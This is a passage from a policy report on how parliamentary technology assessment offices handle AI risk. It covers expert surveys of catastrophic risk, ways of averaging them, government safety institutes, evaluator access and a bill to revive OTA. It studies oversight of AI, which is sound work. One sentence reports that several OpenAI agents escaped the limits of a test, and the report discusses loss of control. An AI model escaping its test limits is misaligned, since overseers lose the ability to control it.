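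### How the German study fits with the office's other work

The study of biological weapons is unusual in TAB's own work on AI. TAB lists nine studies and briefs for 2024 and 2025 that centre on AI or automated data analysis, and the other eight deal with deepfakes, personnel data in public administration, education, electricity networks, football, the creative industries, rare cancers and "large action models", which are AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. For these agents, the office named data protection, trust and regulation as the main issues. An earlier report on ChatGPT covered its uses in education and research, its limits and its possible negative effects, according to TAB's *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*.

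The office also uses generative AI and has published guidelines for doing so. It recognises that this use could make its perspectives less diverse and increase its dependence on AI providers. That dependence deserves attention because the office may have to judge those providers.

The next table compares the five texts on the same points.

| Text | Who set the question | Extreme harm | Uncertainty | What follows |
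|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1985 | House committees | Failure of automated systems, in passing | Nobody can schedule scientific breakthroughs | Consider more civilian funding for long-term research |
| Austrian Parliament, 2018 | Institutes monitoring technology for parliament | Loss of control | Development is largely unpredictable | No options |
| EPTA, 2023 | Catalan presidency | A reference to films | Effects on jobs are "far from certain" | Regulation, training, perhaps national language models |
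| EPTA, 2024 | Norwegian presidency | None in the pages counted | Nobody can predict capabilities well | Labelling, monitoring agencies, guidelines for parties and officials |
| TAB, 2026 | Defence Committee | Biological weapons | Future change is impossible to assess reliably | Continuous monitoring |

### Why loss of control received so little attention

What parliaments asked for explains much of what these offices studied. OTA examined catastrophic software failure when a law required it to, and the German office examined biological weapons when the Defence Committee took the initiative. Neither office avoided the subject of mass death. This explains less about the network, which chose its own topics in 2023 and 2024. The presiding offices probably chose democracy and work because every member could contribute to those subjects.

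In July 2026 Germany's TAB announced its newest programme, twelve studies chosen from about 50 proposals by the parties and committees. They include studies of AI in the cultural and media sectors, AI in health care, the automated processing of laws, and the potential and risks of AI agents. None has loss of control in its title. The announcement does not list the rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether nobody suggested the subject or the parties could not agree on it.

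A second possible explanation is parliaments' legislative work, since an office that helps members with a pending law will naturally adopt much of the law's definition of the problem. While the network was writing its first report, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, which EPTA describes as sorting AI systems by the risk they pose to people's fundamental rights. The harms in the joint reports, such as discrimination, opacity and deception, fit that law closely. *AI-related activities*, an overview by the European Parliament's office, STOA, also presents AI largely through the Act and its implementation.

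This explains what the offices emphasised better than what they left out, because politicians were already discussing extreme risks. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a speech to the European Parliament that repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the speech in September 2023, less than a month before the Barcelona conference.

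British members of parliament have since pressed the subject themselves. They held a debate on AI safety, and the member who opened it thanked the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction* (Westminster Brief). In January 2026 a member asked whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities in the most advanced models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed such risks between them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By 2026 some members plainly wanted such advice, though this does not prove that members wanted it in 2023.

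A lack of expertise is not a convincing explanation in Germany. The parliamentary office is a unit of ITAS, the technology assessment institute at Karlsruhe (TAB, *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft*). In 2024 and 2025 ITAS ran a project, funded by the federal research ministry, on whether AI could escape human control (ITAS, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*). The researchers planned a literature review, interviews and a Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds.

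Expertise did influence how they studied the subject. According to its description, the project will analyse "the discourse on this fear", including its narratives and visions, and evaluate the arguments. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 academic papers for the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and describe the plausibility of AI surpassing human control as highly contested. This work is useful because a legislature ought to know which assumptions a warning depends on. But a member of parliament who wants to know how companies test for dangerous behaviour, or what the state could do if a test went badly, needs a different kind of study.

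The project description also gives the most explicit reason for the gap that any of these bodies offers. ITAS writes that nobody yet has a consistent way to assess or respond to the systemic or existential risks that AI might pose. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it does not settle whether a parliamentary office should try. The German office has already assessed gene drives, a technique for spreading genetic changes through wild populations. It found considerable uncertainty and possible irreversible effects on the environment. Even without a settled method, it concluded that the essentials were controllable systems, robust risk testing and clear conditions for approval. Those three headings would be enough for a first study of advanced AI.

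The offices may also have judged the risk too speculative. OTA said so in 1985, about machines that nobody knew how to build. In 2023 the Catalan contributors expressed similar doubts about language models, which they said had "very shallow reasoning capabilities" and no awareness of the world. That described the chatbots of 2023, but later systems are far more capable. In 2024 the network wrote that nobody could say how advanced the systems would become, so the limits of current models were already a much weaker reason for judging the risk too speculative.

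The offices covered AI's effect on elections even though harm had not yet clearly occurred, arguing that missing evidence should not end the inquiry. They did not apply that argument to loss of control, and the pages covered by the count contain no explanation for the difference. If the editors had deliberately set the subject aside, they would normally have left some trace, such as a paragraph explaining why. The choice of topics therefore seems a better explanation than a considered dismissal, at least for the opening summaries.

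The German study of AI agents should be a better test than any of these reports, because the office will have to decide whether to include an agent that escapes its test limits along with the questions about data protection and trust it raised before.

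## 2022 to 2026: Balanced advice when experts disagree about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, by 2100. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), put it at 0.12%.

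Parliamentary offices have mostly sought balance by seating rival interests on a panel and setting out policy options. This helps less when two groups disagree about a number. An office can't simply take the midpoint, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is half the worried group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean is about 1.5%, which is about a thirteenth of the worried group's figure and 13 times the sceptics'.

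The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives an office no reason to ignore either superforecasters or subject experts as less credible. It assesses predictions about threats to humanity that 169 members of the two groups made in a 2022 contest. The groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, though near-term questions are a weak test of judgement about 2100.

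### Who answered, and what they said

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at major conferences and in journals. One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

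Newer surveys cover different respondents and different disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries. They answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025 and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

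*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026.

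| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: 29 subject experts and 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians of 3% and 0.38% |
| 2023: 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Late 2025: specialists in AI risk | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
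| February 2026: 59 people at the summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| May to June 2026: the standing expert panel | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if it progresses rapidly |

Even these figures understate the disagreement. According to a comment under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament ran from about one in a million to 37%, with seven participants left out.

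### Why the answers differ

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. In the ninth wave of the institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by then was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. An office could therefore accurately report either 62% or 1% as the experts' probability of an AI disaster. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, so they are not simply more optimistic than the experts.

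Newspapers usually leave out the definition of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reduced the Delphi result to a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions". But a specialist who expected a $100 billion cyberattack that killed nobody was counted in that figure. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial run, because some AI-related losses already exceed that amount each year.

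The results also depend on who answers. Before the public event at Harvard began, the attendees, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues could track two of their four recruiting methods, and 163 of the 826 people they invited through those two (20%) completed the study. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

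The format of the question can matter more than either. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public about extinction. The median answer fell from 5% to one in 15 million when they showed people different example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts are probably harder to sway, but the format may still affect their answers.

Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 question promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, add that the question treats researchers as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of defining the risk. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take their own survey. The response rate was 7.6%,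 and they analysed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. This is good evidence about priorities, but it doesn't contradict the previous year's median of 5%. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about unemployment, which seems far more likely. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the replies. They put "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories. With existential risk, these add up to about 10%, close to malicious use, although some replies fell into more than one category and some worries about control are about ordinary errors.

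Some surveys also cover people's general fears or the policies they favour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a sizable minority who fear that AI will escape human control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A legislature would find such a preference easier to use than a probability, but it combines a judgement about danger with a judgement about what is worth giving up to avoid it, so an office that wants to distinguish the two has to ask about them separately.

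### A panel of twenty

Much depends on how an office uses experts' estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose it asks twenty experts for the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Twelve say 0.1%, five say 2% and three say 20%. The last three are tail estimates, meaning probabilities for a very harmful outcome that most of the other experts think very unlikely. Suppose also that the legislature has decided to require outside safety tests of advanced AI if the risk reaches 1%.

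| Summary | How to calculate it | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle | 0.1% | No tests |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the twentieth root | About 0.5% | No tests |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by twenty | About 3.6% | Tests |

Each way of averaging the experts' estimates can be defended. The arithmetic mean is right if each expert is equally likely to have the correct figure. The median suits someone who suspects that extreme answers are careless. The geometric mean compares estimates by ratio, so 20% is as far from 2% as 2% is from 0.2%.

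Each method is also sensitive to a few answers. Three of the twenty experts account for 84% of the arithmetic mean. The median does not depend on how high their estimates are, but if two of the twelve sceptics changed their answer to 2%, it would rise from 0.1% to just over 1% and reverse the advice. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nineteen experts said, and some researchers in the 2023 survey did answer 0%.

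An office could also worry that it had recruited too many alarmed people. In this example, that would change the advice only if the imbalance were extreme. If the three alarmed people were twice as likely as the others to accept the invitation, the corrected arithmetic mean would be about 2.2%. They would have to be about ten times as likely for the mean to fall to 1%.

The gap between median and mean also appears in real surveys. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts by what year there would be a 50% chance that machines could match people at most jobs. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the median answer as 2040 and the mean as 2081. The mean is later because no answer could be earlier than the survey, but some were thousands of years away.

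The 1% threshold is a choice too. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 0.1% chance of losing them amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A sensible threshold also depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report dangerous test results places little burden on them and might be justified at 0.1%, whereas halting development would need a much stronger case. An office can help by listing several measures with the probability at which each would be justified. Members could then see whether their disagreement about the risk changes what they would do.

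### Four ways to report the panel

The office still has to decide what to print.

| Method | What the report would say about the twenty | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | "The experts agree that the risk cannot be ruled out and needs monitoring." | Their estimates differ by a factor of 200 |
| Median | "The typical expert puts the risk at 0.1%." | Eight of the twenty are above the threshold |
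| Full distribution | "Twelve said 0.1%, five said 2% and three said 20%." | Why they differ, and who is missing from the panel |
| Conditional statement | "If an AI system can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer should submit it to outside tests before release." | How likely the condition is, and whether anyone would notice in time |

Committees produce consensus text most easily, since everyone can sign a sentence that says very little. Such text also gives power to whoever drafts it, as the environmental groups complained in Berlin. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, but not on severity, where consensus text would have done the most harm. Instead, they asked each expert to spread 100 points across five levels of harm and reported averages and distributions, because a single answer from each expert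 would have hidden how uncertain the experts were. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes.

A median works well if opinions cluster around a centre, but they may not. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts whether the most advanced AI would stay in the hands of a few actors until 2035. Of these, 46% thought it would, 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and hardly anyone was in between. A median would either describe a position that almost nobody holds or present the slightly larger camp's view as typical.

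**A full distribution** opens up the choice in Andy Stirling's sense, and it shows disagreement most accurately of the four. But a member who wants no regulation can quote the twelve, and one who wants a ban can quote the three. Readers may also treat the twenty answers as independent evidence, although some of the experts may have read the same papers.

A parliamentary researcher who asked a chatbot for the expert view would make an extreme version of that mistake, getting a moderate figure and no hint of the dispute behind it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models have learned from much of the same text,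 so their agreement adds little evidence.

Conditional statements can help people who disagree about a probability to agree on a plan. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, based on a 1% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. A worried expert's 20% might come from an 80% chance of the ability and a 25% chance of catastrophe. Their estimates differ 80-fold on whether the ability will appear but only 2.5-fold on whether it would then lead to catastrophe. Both could support strict tests that begin once the ability appears.

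This fails if the sceptic also thinks the ability will probably appear but expects people to cope with it. The 2022 tournament suggests that both kinds of disagreement exist. When superforecasters had to assume that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to about 1%. That was still only a third of the experts' estimate without the assumption.

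The 2026 panel applied the method on a larger scale. Its rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and its slow one describes AI that is only a capable assistant. A member can see from the medians of 10% and 2%, respectively, how much depends on the pace of progress, but can't tell which figure to use without knowing which scenario is likelier. The Delphi study has a similar problem with policies. Its specialists lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed "pragmatic" precautions. The description of those precautions was deliberately brief, so specialists may have imagined different laws.

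A condition also needs exact wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in a survey when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. That distinction is a technicality in a forecast, but companies and regulators would go to court over it if a safety law took effect only when such a condition was met.

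### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many pumps have failed, but there is no such record for AI systems killing a tenth of humanity. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has called such estimates a wild guess. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies. They add that experts disagree most about risks with no historical rate, such as misaligned AI. On this view, a figure like 21.5% gives a legislature unjustified confidence.

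Numbers can also lead to mistakes that words might not. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it asked experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had developed as a given scenario described. Its report then presented the average answer, 23% for one scenario, as the scenario's probability. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

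This objection has good replies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody can know an objective probability of AI catastrophe, but argues that subjective estimates still matter for setting priorities. Hinton himself puts the risk at 10% to 20%. The paper also lists estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. The difference between 20% and 99.9% may mean little, but a government that should act on a 20% risk might not need to act on a 0.1% risk.

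Leaving the numbers out is also a framing choice. A member who has to vote on a safety law must judge, at least roughly, whether the danger justifies the law's cost. If an office provides no figure, the member will take one from the press, a lobbyist or intuition. A newspaper had already read OTA's unquantified warning about missile defence software as a prediction of likely failure. Saying nothing about the risk is worse, because readers may take that to mean it is zero.

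*Big bang, low bar* makes a related argument against a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. This justifies studying a risk with a 0.1% probability, but it doesn't establish which measures to take, and anyone can invent a disaster bad enough to pass such a test. An office therefore also needs an account of how the disaster could happen, which specialists can criticise step by step.

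The objection applies most to a single figure with a decimal point and least to a range reported with the question asked, the sample and the reasons given. An office could report how many experts gave estimates in each of several rough bands, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and above 10%, which is about as much detail as the estimates can support.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

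Some critics object even to studying extreme risks because they fear that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

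Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about its immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. The fourth saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

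The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the researchers report no figure.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
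| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in most comparisons, no less worried about immediate harms. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). If the drop were real, it would support the critics, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group of that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

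This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or fake news. But it covers one exposure to five headlines, not years of coverage. People could also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, whereas a legislature has to divide its committee time between subjects.

### Attention inside institutions

The critics' better argument is about institutions, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

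A parliamentary office faces this trade-off too. The German office can take up only a fraction of the proposals it receives, so a study of loss of control would displace another study. An office might also hire specialists in extreme risks who then suggest more studies of them. To check this, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and lists of studies over several years, much as Ban and colleagues did with witnesses after OTA closed.

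*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction feeds excitement and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment raised the fears. This addresses a claim about the industry, but not whether extreme risks and present harms compete for a committee's time. The European network's reports of 2023 and 2024, at least, show little sign that extreme risks crowded out present harms.

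The two subjects don't always compete. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model can help people with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model itself could reduce several dangers at once. A committee that secured outside access to a company's tests could use it to look for both bias and dangerous abilities. Members would not need to agree on which danger matters more to support such measures.

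## 2023 to 2026: New expert bodies on AI risk and the bill to restore OTA

Since 2023 governments have created several bodies to assess the risks of advanced AI, and none of them belongs to a legislature. The first came out of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a regular scientific report on AI risk and Britain launched an institute to test models. The United States announced its own institute the same week. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI.

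### Who assesses AI risk for governments

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and about ways to make it safer. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

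The British government has a larger role in the report than any other government. It commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat that supports the writers, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Its technology department also published the 2026 edition in its research series.

The report's contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the more worried experts, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that society can handle AI much as it has handled other powerful technologies. This range of opinion makes the report hard for either camp to dismiss. It may also lead the writers to choose wording that both camps can accept, even though legislators most need to know where the camps disagree.

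The experts make no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainability think tank IISD, highlights incident reporting and tests for dangerous abilities. A legislator could easily mistake that list for the outline of a bill, although it leaves open who would have to do these things and what would happen if they refused.

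The UK AI Security Institute runs its own experiments. For example, its staff test a model's hacking ability by building a simulated company network and seeing whether the model can take it over. The institute is part of the technology department and answers to a minister. Britain set it up without a legal power to demand models, so it has relied on agreements with companies. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits to attract good researchers, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

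Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. The Commerce Secretary removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The executive branch created the center and could therefore close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

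The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The General Assembly wants a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026 and describes it as covering AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That scope is broader than that of Bengio's team, which concentrates on risks and how to reduce them. The panel's remit excludes military uses, so governments need another source of advice on AI in weapons.

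| Body | Who commissions it | Who writes | Policy recommendations | Access to models | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | Over 100 independent experts | None | None of its own; reviews existing research | No single government; the experts control the content |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Its own staff | Can advise ministers | Tests models by agreement with companies | The technology minister |
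| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Its own staff | Voluntary standards and guidance | Tests models by agreement with companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | 40 experts | None | None of its own; reviews existing research | General Assembly |

Legislators can read what these bodies publish but cannot request a study from any of them. The two institutes that can test models take their priorities from ministers. Congress was in a similar position before it created OTA.

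### What companies let outside evaluators publish

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from private evaluators, mostly nonprofits and small firms, that examine models by arrangement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for this work in the autumn of 2026.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

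Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similarly close, but bank examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to answer them, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

The agreed scope probably matters most to a legislature. Readers can see that a company has blacked out a paragraph and ask why, but they cannot tell from a finished report which questions the evaluator had no permission to examine. OTA printed the tables of contents of the missile defence chapters that the Pentagon withheld. Evaluators could similarly publish the agreed scope and a list of what they asked to see but could not.

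A delay of a few months can be a long one in this field. It matters less if the evaluator can refuse it, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to agree.

### The bill for a Congressional Office of Technology

On 29 October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. Three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, co-sponsored it, as did Obernolte, whose own bill would give the executive branch's testing center a legal basis. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026), argues that Congress needs unbiased assessments of AI, fusion energy and biotechnology before it writes laws about them.

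The bill would revive OTA under a new name. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The office could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. It would report on emerging trends "of national importance" and coordinate with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The bill specifies no funding, but supporters most recently requested $6 million.

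The bill had only just been introduced when Will wrote on 2 November 2026. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to start again, as they have done several times.

Support for the bill had been shrinking. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), a 2019 version had 51 co-sponsors in the House, one of them a Republican. The next had 31 and the one after that 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis was the bill's main Republican supporter in the Senate, but his staff said, before he announced his retirement in June 2025, that he would not sponsor it again. The 2026 bill has a Republican among its lead sponsors, so it starts from a better position than its two predecessors in the House, but it still needs far more support to reach a majority.

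Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so members have also simply asked for funding. Takano (2024), in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, asked House appropriators for $6 million for the "already authorized" office. Duffany reports that 34 House Democrats signed a letter in May 2025 asking for the same sum.

OTA's last annual budget was about $45 million in today's money. At the same cost per head, the $6 million would pay for about 27 people. Zach Graves, who co-wrote a 2020 proposal for a new office, told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million.

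### What the 2023 version would have changed

In 2023, Takano and his co-sponsors introduced a bill to correct what they saw as faults in the old OTA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) would have let any member of Congress request a study, which the 1972 Act did not allow, and required the office to explain to that member how it decided on the request. The board would also have held an annual meeting at which any member of Congress could propose subjects.

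The bill was also meant to make the office faster and more useful for drafting laws. Staff could have briefed members and helped with the technical parts of bills without waiting for the board, and could have shared preliminary findings. The bill called for speed but set no deadline, so the two-week rule goes further. The majority and minority leaders in each house would have chosen board members together, whereas in 1972 Congress had left the House appointments to the Speaker alone.

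Another clause required the office, to the "greatest extent practicable", to carry out equal numbers of studies for members of each party. The minority had no such provision at OTA. But if members of the majority party submitted only three requests in a year, a strict reading would limit the minority to three as well. A party that wanted less scrutiny of a technology could therefore reduce it somewhat by requesting no studies. The qualification would have let the office ignore this tactic, at the risk of a dispute over its fairness.

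### The case for the office and the doubts about it

Supporters' main argument is that Congress now gets too much of its information from the industry it wants to regulate. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ about 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. In a single year, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying, as much as supporters have requested for the whole new office, and Meta spent $26 million.

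Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Whoever advises these staff will help choose which problem to address as well as how to address it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as wanting to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" before it legislates.

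GAO thinks it can meet the need. Its science unit published close to 40 technology assessments between 2019 and September 2025, along with two-page explainers, including one on AI agents. Its chief scientist told Duffany that the unit could serve "almost any congressional S&T need". Supporters of the bill reply that the new office would do a different job. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service must cover every subject before Congress, while the new office would combine quick answers with deeper studies under a bipartisan board.

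GAO's unit is also vulnerable. A 2025 House Republican spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49%, and the head of GAO warned that this would mean losing 63% of its staff and curtailing its science work. Daniel Schuman, who wrote the 2020 proposal with Graves, concluded that technology assessment needs its own line in the budget. But OTA had its own line and Congress removed it in one summer, so neither arrangement protects an adviser from leaders who want to cut it.

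Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute supports better advice for Congress but doubts that Congress wants it. He told Transformer that members can fund their support agencies at any level they like but do not seem to want to. Voters often believe Congress already has too many staff. Erica Goldman, whose account of OTA's closure blamed weak demand, is more hopeful. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists the same week, she says she thinks a new office can last if it builds demand from the start. The two-week answers and the right of any member to ask would help, because members who had used the office would have a reason to defend it.

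Congress could also choose a smaller change. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology circulated two draft bills and invited members to sponsor them. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's science unit permanent in law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an adviser's office that directs members to existing experts and does extra research only when nobody else covers a question.

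| Proposal | Who would run it | How it would help members | Weak point for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10946 | A new office with a board from both parties | Answers within two weeks, plus longer studies | No stated funding |
| Tech FUTURES draft | GAO | Keeps the existing science unit going | Auditors' habits suit programmes that already exist |
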